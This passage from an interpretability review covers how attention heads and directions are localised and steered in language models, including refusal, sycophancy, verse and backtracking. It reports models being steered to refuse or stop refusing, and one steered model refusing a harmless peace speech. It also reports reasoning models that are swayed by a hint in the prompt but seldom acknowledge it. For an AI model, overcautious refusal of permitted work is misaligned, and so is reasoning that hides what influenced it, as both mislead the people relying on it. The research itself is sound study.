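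In Falcon-Mamba, a probe could detect harmful requests from the step size, an internal quantity that controls how much each token changes the recurrent state. But holding the step size constant left refusals unchanged, so refusal doesn't seem to require the information the probe read there.

Cheng and colleagues and Siu and colleagues both changed refusals with stream directions, so these directions do not always fail. In the comparison on Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan used the same strength for both directions, and they appear to have chosen it to suit the direction from the attention output. They report that a stream direction can work in Falcon-Mamba over a narrow range of lower strengths. Caution is warranted here because Robertson and colleagues found usable directions by searching over layers and strengths that earlier studies had fixed in advance.

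For localisation, a direction taken from one component's output favours that component. In the two-entry example, the attention output and everything written earlier contribute equally along the attention direction, but the attention output accounts for only 15% of the total along the stream direction. The equal split is right if the second entry has nothing to do with refusal, while the 15% figure may be closer if the model also uses topic to decide whether to refuse. Siu and colleagues used the stream direction, so their ranking may give some credit to components that respond to the topics of harmful requests. Repeating the ranking with directions from several component outputs would show how much it depends on this choice.

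## Antonyms and other relations: two methods that choose different heads

The refusal studies found that how much a component writes along a direction can poorly predict the effect of intervening on that component. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar mismatch among attention heads that handle relations between words, such as that between "hot" and its antonym "cold". The heads that best represented a relation were almost entirely different from the heads that made the model apply it.

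### Function vectors and concept vectors

A model can infer a relation from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should output "dirty". In 2023, Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of a few heads on such prompts and showed that the resulting vector can make a model perform the same task on other prompts. They called it a function vector, and other researchers have often treated these vectors as representations of the relation itself.

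To choose the heads for a function vector, Opiełka and colleagues scramble the examples. "House → cold, eagle → small, clean →" shows no consistent relation, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact antonym prompts, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. A head's score is its average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_d}\Big[P(y\mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a_d)-P(y\mid \tilde p)\Big].$$

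Each dataset $d$ contains one relation in one format. Its set of scrambled prompts is $\tilde P_d$, the right answer is $y$, and the head's average output on the intact prompts is $\bar a_d$. Because the average mixes prompts with different answers, a head can't score well just by encoding one answer, such as "dirty".

The score for concept vectors involves no intervention. It uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Opiełka and colleagues run the model on prompts for every relation in every format, and compute the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for each pair of prompts. They then test whether pairs that share a relation are more similar than other pairs:

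$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a)=\rho\Big(\cos\big(a(p_i),a(p_j)\big),\ \mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Big)_{i<j},$$

where $c_i$ is the relation in prompt $p_i$, the second term is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs. To score well, a head must give similar outputs for antonyms in an English list and antonyms in a multiple-choice quiz. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the $K$ heads with the highest AIE, and the concept vector is the same sum for the $K$ heads with the highest RSA score.

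The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category ("apple → fruit"), cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each was tested with open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

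The two scores peaked in similar layers but picked different heads. The table shows how many heads appeared in both rankings, next to the average overlap between two random sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
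| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The top heads are clearly different, but the longer lists share several times more heads than expected by chance. Some of this overlap probably arises because both methods tend to select heads from the same layers. For example, if both sets of 100 heads in Llama 8B fell within the same third of the layers, about 29 would match by chance.

A high RSA score doesn't necessarily mean that a head represents the relation. Every present-to-past prompt is about verbs and every singular-to-plural prompt is about nouns, so a head that tracks parts of speech would also group these prompts by relation.

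### Whether function vectors share anything across formats

In Llama 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. For concept vectors, the average was 0.55, so they also carry some information about format. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than an "antonym" concept shared across formats.

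But nearly orthogonal vectors can share a component. Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for "antonym" and the other two for the formats. The vectors $(1,5,0)$ and $(1,0,5)$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.04, although both have the same "antonym" entry. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would reveal the shared component.

When Opiełka and colleagues patched heads' average outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended prompts in English, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, so its output must contain something that works in both formats. In all six combinations of source and target format, at least one of the five strongest heads was also among the top five for function vectors, and none of them was among the top five for concept vectors. However, patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts had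 effects of at most 0.02, so the rankings in that direction are weak evidence.

### Steering within and outside the original format

To compare how well the vectors steer models, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts that mix three examples of one relation with two English-to-French translations. Unsteered models tended to translate the last word, and steering was meant to make them apply the other relation. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability in Llama 70B when the last word was "salty" and the vector came from antonym prompts. Without steering, "sweet" had a probability of 2%.

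| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, the starts of French words for "sweet" | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

This is a single example, but the general results were similar. Function vectors had larger effects when they came from the same format as the test prompt, while concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the format. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms when the test prompt was in Spanish. Opiełka and colleagues used high strengths in these experiments. In Llama 70B, they added ten times the summed output of five heads, which amplifies any information about the format along with the relation.

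Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can also introduce one. Steering showed that later layers can respond to an amplified concept vector, but patching gave no evidence that models normally rely on the heads that supply it, even though those heads represent the relation. The function-vector heads do drive the answer, but their outputs mostly reflect the prompt's format.

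### Ranking heads by similarity to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, introduced another method that chooses heads by what they write, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD). It starts from a concept vector $v$, which here can be any direction for the concept, such as a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder direction. A head's score is the average cosine similarity between its output and $v$ on a set $P$ of texts with the concept:

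$$\mathrm{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(a(p),\,v\big).$$

The highest-scoring heads form a module, usually of 3 to 10. Su and colleagues then multiply the outputs of these heads by a number $s$. A value above 1 should strengthen the concept, and a value below 1 should weaken or reverse it.

SAMD has two weaknesses as a localisation method. It ignores the length of a head's output, so a head that writes almost nothing can still rank first. It also uses only texts with the concept, so it can't show whether a head behaves differently on texts without it. In the earlier example, components A, B and C have cosine similarities with $v$ of 0.99, 0.27 and 0.50. SAMD would rank A first, although A writes the same amount along $v$ on every text.

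The best evidence for the method comes from a test on French. Su and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder direction to choose five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-it, all in layer 16 or later of the model's 26 layers. They then asked the model 3,188 questions in French. Multiplying the outputs of the five heads by −1 reduced the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. When they steered with the autoencoder direction itself, the lowest share across the strengths they tried was 3.98%.

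The French test shows that a few heads can control the language of an answer. But the edit reverses the heads' entire output, including parts unrelated to French. In a test on "San Francisco", the model listed New York City, London and Chicago as cities in California when the chosen heads were reversed. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder direction covers more than one concept, but reversing the whole output could have the same result even if the direction covered only one. Reflecting only the part of each head's output along $v$ would separate the two explanations.

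The results for reasoning are weaker. Su and colleagues took the average activation on 100 maths problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but had no contrasting set to subtract, so much of that average is probably common to all texts. Strengthening the five chosen heads raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. On the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, the gain in Llama is about 11 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The 100 problems also came from the test set, though Su and colleagues didn't use the answers.

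Su and colleagues also tested an image classifier. The concept vector for each label, such as "tabby cat", was the row of the final matrix that computes the label's score. Reversing three heads reduced accuracy on the chosen label to 0% and had little effect on the other labels on average. The "tabby cat" heads were mostly in the last layers, which they take as evidence that the model represents image labels there. But their method favours late heads because it searches for heads that write directly towards the label's score. An earlier head that detects whiskers and passes the information on in another form would rank low.

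### Reading a circuit from the answer

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, make a stronger claim about alignment. They propose that processing an answer such as "Paris" on its own reveals the direction along which the model would produce it, so researchers can find the components of a circuit without interventions or gradients. For the answers "Paris" and "Rome", they run each word through the model alone and subtract the final activations to get $\Delta r$. They then run a pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and score each component by

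$$S_c=\Big\langle \Delta o_c,\ \frac{W_c^{\top}\Delta r}{\lVert\Delta r\rVert}\Big\rangle .$$

Here $\Delta o_c$ is the difference between the component's internal activations on the two prompts, and $W_c$ is the matrix that turns them into its output. The paper argues that this avoids noise that would arise from comparing the output itself with $\Delta r$. But the two calculations are identical, because

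$$\langle \Delta o_c,\ W_c^{\top}\Delta r\rangle=\langle W_c\,\Delta o_c,\ \Delta r\rangle .$$

The score is therefore the difference in a component's direct contribution between two prompts, along a direction taken from the answers. The method still requires counterfactual prompts.

Direct contributions miss components that act through others, so Saurez and colleagues add a second step. They estimate how much each earlier component contributes to the queries, keys and values of the heads that matter, and pass the scores back through the layers. They compared the resulting circuits with those from attribution patching of connections, on three tasks and four small models. They measured how far the behaviour of circuits of various sizes was from that of the full model, where 0 is ideal. Their method scored between 0.01 and 0.13. It was worse than plain attribution patching in seven of eleven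 comparisons, tied in three and better in one. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points did better than their method in all eleven, though usually by 0.04 or less.

These scores are good for a method without gradients, but they may have a simpler explanation than a trace of the computation in the answer. All four models use the same matrix to look up input words and score output words. The activation for "Paris" starts as the word's vector in that matrix, and if enough of it remains at the last layer, $\Delta r$ will point roughly in the direction that raises the logit of "Paris" over "Rome". Any component that changes the answer directly has to write along that direction. Testing a model with separate input and output matrices would help distinguish the two explanations.

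In one steering test on Llama 3.2 1B, Saurez and colleagues took directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy" and used them to steer 25 heads. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the answers, compared with 53.1% when the model only received the instruction. The effect varied widely by emotion. Steering raised the figure for joy from 49.0% to 87.8% but lowered it for anger from 55.1% to 24.5%. Because the directions came from instructions rather than isolated answers, the test provides little evidence about the original hypothesis.

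### The same-answer control

A head that aligns with "Paris" minus "Rome" may help recall capitals, or it may only carry the word "Paris" after other components have retrieved it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a control that separates a computation from its answer.

Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from "8 + 2 =" into the run on "8 − 2 =", and the model's score for "10" rises. The head may have transferred addition, or just the number 10. The same-answer control instead copies the head's output from a prompt that reaches 10 by another computation, such as "5 × 2 =". If the score for "10" rises as much as before, the head probably carried the answer. A second control copies from another subtraction prompt, which can't transfer addition. If the score for "10" still rises as much, the head carries something more general about the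 prompt.

Quirke applied such controls to heads in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The heads looked promising by the usual standards:

- removing them damaged one kind of task more than the others;
- a simple classifier could read task information from their outputs;
- in most cases, restoring their original outputs on the prompt repaired most of the damage.

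None of the tested heads cleanly transferred a computation to another prompt. In Qwen, restoring one head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage to clock-time problems. Copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But copying from a source prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. This is not surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where it can only combine information from individual words.

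A small subspace in one of Qwen's middle-layer heads carried information about ordered choices, such as largest and smallest, but it also failed the same-answer control. Steering with it raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222, but prompts with the same answer and a different computation had about the same effect. Steering also did not change which answer ranked first on the cases chosen as the hardest test.

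Quirke interprets these failures cautiously, partly because the full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method did detect a known function vector, which raised the success rate on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The transfer experiments also had to override an explicit request, so they might have missed a head that does carry the computation.

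In both SAMD and Circuit Fingerprints, a head can align with a direction by writing the answer, which is the problem the same-answer control detects. For the Paris example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" would be a useful control. Heads that score equally well on this prompt and the one about the capital of France are more likely to write "Paris" than to recall capitals.

### Redundant causes

A head that drives the answer can be hard to find if another head can do the same job. Mueller distinguishes two forms of this redundancy. In overdetermination, the case described earlier, two components are active and either is enough on its own, so breaking one at a time reveals neither. In preemption, the second component is a backup that matters only when the first is missing.

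Backup heads are examples of preemption. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. He points out that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each has some measurable effect.

Many tests on the intact model fail to detect backups. Suppose the output is $\max(A,\,0.9B)$, with $A=B=1$. Removing $B$ leaves the output at 1, and the gradient with respect to $B$ is zero. If $A$ is already missing, removing $B$ lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Removing an unrelated component has no effect in either case, so only a test with $A$ missing can distinguish it from $B$.

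Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method, CoAx. They first remove a known set of heads $S$, then measure how much more it matters to remove another head $u$:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal E(z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the heads in $M$. The function $\mathcal E$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each word weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change.

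In a test of CoAx on the names task in GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

CoAx ranked a backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 75.8% for measuring effects only after the removal. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered CoAx's score to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on disturbing the model.

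Wang and colleagues compiled the list of eight backups by removing the main heads, so a method that does the same has an advantage in this test. In the follow-up experiment, which is more independent, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the heads CoAx had selected at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply.

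### Whether models repair themselves

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already respond to the main one in the undamaged model, and that ablation only moves them along a fixed line. They dispute the description of this compensation as self-repair, a term researchers often use as if the backups switched on in response to damage.

To test this, they change the main component gradually. Let $a$ be its activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on a counterfactual prompt. They set the activation to

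$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2},$$

so that $\lambda=1$ leaves the model unchanged, $\lambda=0$ removes the difference between the prompts, and $\lambda=-1$ is an ordinary patch. They then measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer at each setting. Their claim is that

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda ,$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. They call $r$ a counterweight if the slope is negative.

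Suppose effects add up, and the main component contributes $4\lambda$ to the logit difference while a counterweight contributes $1-2\lambda$. In the intact model ($\lambda=1$), they contribute 4 and −1, a total of 3. At $\lambda=0$ they contribute 0 and 1, so the total falls by only 2, although the main component's contribution falls by 4. The counterweight appears to have repaired half the damage, even though the same formula gives its contribution at both values of $\lambda$.

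An ordinary ablation can also be arbitrary on this scale. In the earlier example, projections averaged 12 with the concept and 10 without it, so setting the projection to zero corresponds to $\lambda=-11$, far beyond the counterfactual.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the claim on true and false statements in four chat models. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

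These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but they don't show that every backup works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and measured a single true-or-false answer. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit. In the names task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism.

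The two papers disagree more about the explanation than about the data. A head with the contribution $2-2\lambda$ has no effect in the intact model and an effect of 2 when the signal is gone. CoAx would find this head, and it would look dormant, but its contribution is linear in $\lambda$, as Ahmad and colleagues predict. The effect of the counterweight in the previous example goes from −1 to 1. CoAx compares only the size of the effect, which is 1 in both cases, so it could miss the counterweight.

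Redundancy may also explain why patching the heads behind concept vectors has no effect. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads could be a backup for the function-vector heads. CoAx could test this by removing the function-vector heads and then measuring whether removing the concept-vector heads has a larger effect.

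## Verse, backtracking and hidden hints: behaviours spread over long answers

The names and antonym tasks end in a single word, so one logit difference, or the probability of one word, measures the whole behaviour. Many other behaviours can't be measured by a single word. For example, the answer to "Talk in prose. What is time?" may begin "Time is the unstoppable flow of events", while the answer to "Talk in verse. What is time?" may begin "River without end, time flows silent through". The logit difference between "River" and "Time" is a poor measure of verse, because a poem can also begin with "Time". It would give a high score to a head that makes rivers more likely and miss a head that produces line breaks 20 words later.

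A person or another model could judge a full answer after every patch, but that is slow and expensive with hundreds of heads. A yes-or-no judgement is also coarse, so a head that makes an answer slightly more verse-like may not change it.

### Scoring two whole answers

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, avoid judging new text at this stage by scoring two answers that the model has already written. The probability of a whole answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

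$$\log \pi(r\mid p)=\sum_t \log \pi(r_t\mid p,\,r_{<t}).$$

Small effects add up in this sum. If a patch raises the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.02, the effect is hard to see at any single token, but the total rises by 2, which makes the whole answer about seven times as likely.

Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) then goes as follows.

1. Give the model both prompts and keep both answers, $r_{\text{prose}}$ and $r_{\text{verse}}$.
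2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace the output of one attention head, $z$, with its output on the verse prompt.
3. With the patch in place, compute the probability of each stored answer, and score the head by
$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\log\pi(r_{\text{verse}}\mid p_{\text{prose}},\,z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})-\log\pi(r_{\text{prose}}\mid p_{\text{prose}},\,z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}).$$
4. Repeat for every head, average over many pairs of prompts, and rank the heads.
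5. Steer the highest-ranked heads together and let the model write freely.

The score in step 3 is the difference measured with the patch. Subtracting the difference measured without the patch would give the change the patch causes, but this would lower or raise every head's score by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same.

The sum does not show where in the answer a head has its effect. Once the model has read "River without end", the text suggests verse, whatever the instruction was. Later words may therefore depend less on the patched head, and the opening words would then contribute most of the score.

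### Three tasks and five ways to choose heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on SOLAR, OLMo 2 and Qwen 1.5, three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts that differed in one token. For verse, the prompts said "Respond in verse" or "Respond in prose". For refusal, one pair asked how to plant a bomb or a flower. For sycophancy, the user said "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and then asked for a critique of it.

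They compared five ways of ranking heads. The first two were activation patching, as above, and its gradient approximation, attribution patching. The third, knockout, set a head's output to zero, so it needed no second prompt to supply activations. The other two, linear probes and random choice, were baselines.

The researchers combined each ranking with three kinds of steering. One added a difference in means to the chosen heads, another overwrote their outputs with the average from the contrasting prompts, and the third, called ReFT, trained an edit to produce the desired answers. They tried ten strengths and twelve fractions of the heads, from 1% to all of them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers, which counted as successes only if they got top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. Its verdicts matched a human evaluator's 87% of the time on average.

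Steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by either form of patching, 34% with probes, 27% with random heads and 26% with knockouts, averaged over all models, tasks, kinds of steering, strengths and fractions of heads steered. These averages understate how much the ranking matters, because they include cases where every head was steered and the ranking made no difference. The gap was much larger for verse in SOLAR, where adding a difference in means succeeded 46% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 15% with probes and 13% with random heads.

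The probes may have done worse because they used each head's activation at the end of the prompt and answer together. A head could therefore score well because its activation reflected that the finished text was a poem, even if the head had no part in making the model write one. Knockouts probably fail because the prose prompt contains no instruction to write verse, so removing the output of a head that would carry that instruction reveals little. An earlier workshop version, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, had reported that all three variants it tested consistently beat probes and random choice.

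Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that both forms of patching beat both baselines with $p<0.001$, but this p-value overstates the certainty. The test treats 3,240 settings as independent pairs, although neighbouring strengths and fractions use the same 50 prompts and give related results.

The table gives the best success rates from adding a difference in means to fewer than 10% of the heads, with the fraction of heads in brackets. The last row gives the range across the models on new prompts from other datasets.

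| Model | Refusal | Sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 96% (9%) | 100% (6%) | 94% (9%) |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 94% (9%) | 100% (2%) | 96% (9%) |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 64% (8%) | 100% (1%) | 96% (8%) |
| New prompts | 40–80% | 10–30% | 20–80% |

The figures for individual models are biased upwards, because each is the best result from many settings, measured on the same prompts used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. The best steering strengths were 6 to 10 times the ordinary difference in means, which may push activations off-distribution. In one example, a model steered towards refusal declined to write a speech promoting peace, on the grounds that it might glorify violence.

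### What the sycophancy task locates

The perfect scores for sycophancy are little evidence of where it is located, because steering a random 3% of heads also succeeded every time. The task also reverses the user's opinion rather than removing it, so both prompts still contain a cue for flattery. Patching between them therefore finds heads that carry the opinion, and steering those heads makes the model more critical without necessarily making it more honest.

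This may explain the poor results on new prompts, which contained experts' opinions about language technology and tested whether the model agreed with them. A vector for "the user dislikes this" has no obvious use there. Locating sycophancy itself would require two answers that differ in whether the model defers to the user, while the user's opinion stays the same.

The verse task has a cleaner contrast, and its large gap between heads chosen by patching and heads chosen at random is the best evidence that GCM can locate a style. However, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering all the heads at once worked equally well for some models and tasks, so controlling a behaviour does not always require locating it.

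### Directions for reasoning habits

Verse is easy to pair with prose, but behaviours that appear only occasionally in a long text are harder to pair. For example, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, sometimes backtrack, meaning that they abandon one approach and try another, often after the word "Wait". No one-word change to a maths problem reliably produces the same reasoning without the backtracking.

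Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, instead collected the habit from the text where it occurred. They worked with smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Three of these models solved 500 tasks, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the parts of each solution. For each habit they took the activations on the labelled passages and the token just before each passage, up to ten tokens, and subtracted the average over the full dataset:

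$$u=\mu_{\text{habit}}-\mu_{\text{all}}.$$

Using the overall average instead of the average without the habit makes little difference to the direction. If a fraction $q$ of the tokens show the habit and all tokens have equal weight, then $\mu_{\text{all}}=q\,\mu_{\text{habit}}+(1-q)\,\mu_{\text{other}}$, and so

$$u=(1-q)(\mu_{\text{habit}}-\mu_{\text{other}}).$$

Only the length changes, and they rescaled every vector to the length of the average activation anyway.

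The table gives the average share of sentences that showed each behaviour in five reasoning models and five ordinary ones. It also lists the layers chosen for steering in the three models.

| Habit | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Llama-8B layer | Qwen-1.5B layer | Qwen-14B layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 9% | 2% | 12 | 18 | 29 |
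| Testing examples | 6% | 5% | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Reasoning models also wrote nearly twice as many sentences, so the number of backtracking sentences per answer differs by more than the percentages suggest.

### The direction as the counterfactual change

To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching with the direction in place of a second prompt. The counterfactual activation is $a+u$, so the change that multiplies the gradient is just $u$, and the estimated effect is

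$$\hat I=u^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a}.$$

They computed this just before each labelled passage and averaged the absolute values for each layer. They then chose the layer with the highest average, excluding early layers whose vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular words.

Their output measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If they measured divergence from the model's unedited prediction, the formula would give every layer a score of zero. A prediction's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient at the unedited activation is also zero. The published scores are well above zero, so the calculation must have used some other reference.

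The choice of layer is also rough evidence for other reasons. An absolute change in the next-word prediction could mean more backtracking, less backtracking or general disruption. The step is also as long as the average activation, and Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable for large changes to the whole residual stream. The method selected layer 12 for all four habits in Llama-8B, possibly just because a large vector of any kind has a strong effect there. Scoring random vectors of the same length at every layer would help check this.

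Steering tested this more directly. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made habits such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples more frequent, and subtracting it made them rarer. Venhoff and colleagues show the size of these changes in a bar chart but give no exact figures. GPT-4o labelled the results as well as the training passages, so any mistake it made consistently, such as counting every "Wait" as backtracking, would affect both. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o produced some false positives and missed some cases.

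### Backtracking and confidence

Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the vectors for backtracking and expressing uncertainty represent fundamentally different mechanisms, although the two had a moderate positive cosine similarity. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, give a reason to doubt that the mechanisms are so separate. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at the points where the model proposes an answer and could stop. In 84–89% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

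At each proposal, they added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating from the model's probabilities for the digits. They took the difference in mean activations between proposals with high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For comparison, they estimated a commitment direction from the difference in activations between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones.

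A one-token measure works here because the point where backtracking begins is known. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" followed at least half of the earlier proposals and at most about 2% of the final ones. The table shows the difference between the effects of steering in the two directions, both on the probability of such a word (in percentage points) and on the stated confidence. It uses each model's best direction of each kind.

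| Model | Backtracking: commitment direction | Backtracking: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 | 58.5 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.1 | 64.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 81.4 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as a direction estimated from the behaviour itself, while the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. When steering was applied continuously from one of the earlier proposals, more confidence led to 4.18 fewer proposals and about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, and less confidence led to as many as 4.75 more proposals and 2,500 more tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

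These effects are strong, but they don't establish that confidence normally determines when a model backtracks. Without steering, stated confidence and stopping had a rank correlation of only 0.15, or 0.22 within a single solution. Because few proposals are final, the maximum possible values were 0.59 and 0.57, but the correlations are weak even compared with those. Strong enough steering along the confidence direction may override whatever else usually determines whether the model continues.

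A direction can also exist in a model that doesn't use it for the behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a direction that is present in both base models and the reasoning models trained from them, but induces backtracking only in the reasoning models. The paper's interpretation is that the base model already represents some related concept, and further training trains it to backtrack in response. Finding where the direction is written would not distinguish the two models, because the difference must lie in the later components that read it.

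### Suggestions that the reasoning doesn't mention

Some influences on a long answer leave no labelled passages. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models real accounts of ethical disputes and asked whether each account's author was in the wrong. Half the prompts also included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

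The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It may have altered more answers than these net changes imply, because it can also push a model towards the right answer when the author really is in the wrong. A keyword search followed by a manual check found that Gemma openly acknowledged the suggestion in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113 of 500, though the search may have missed others.

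To find out what the suggestion changed, Im and colleagues run the same response after two prompts, one with the suggestion and one without, and compare the model's next-word predictions at every token. If they used a different response for each prompt, the two could differ in hundreds of words by chance, and comparing their activations token by token would be meaningless. They run the comparison on both the response the model wrote with the suggestion and the one it wrote without it.

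### An edit trained to match the predictions

The next step is to reproduce the suggestion's effect, or remove it, by changing activations in the middle of the model. Im and colleagues train a small network, the edit module, that looks at the residual stream $h_j$ at each token and computes a vector to add:

$$h'_j=h_j+F_\theta(h_j).$$

This edit depends on the activation, unlike a steering vector, which is the same at every token. The module scales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it separately by two learned matrices. It passes one result through a smooth nonlinear function, then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. One output matrix turns the product into an edit that imitates adding the suggestion, and another into an edit that imitates removing it.

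Training minimises the average divergence between the target predictions, $p_{\text{tgt}}$, and those of the edited model, $p_\theta$, over a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p^t_{\text{tgt}}(v)\,\log\frac{p^t_{\text{tgt}}(v)}{p^t_\theta(v)} .$$

The inner sum over possible next words $v$ is the KL divergence. To save computation, it covers only the most likely words and the word that actually comes next. If $D$ is the divergence without any edit, the recovery is $1-\mathcal L/D$, which is 0 for an edit that does nothing and 1 for a perfect match.

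In DeepSeek, the module recovered 47.8% of the difference. A module trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations matched those activations more closely but recovered only 20.4%. In Gemma, the same kind of training moved the predictions further from the target, giving a negative recovery. An edit can evidently match most of an activation and still miss the parts that affect the output.

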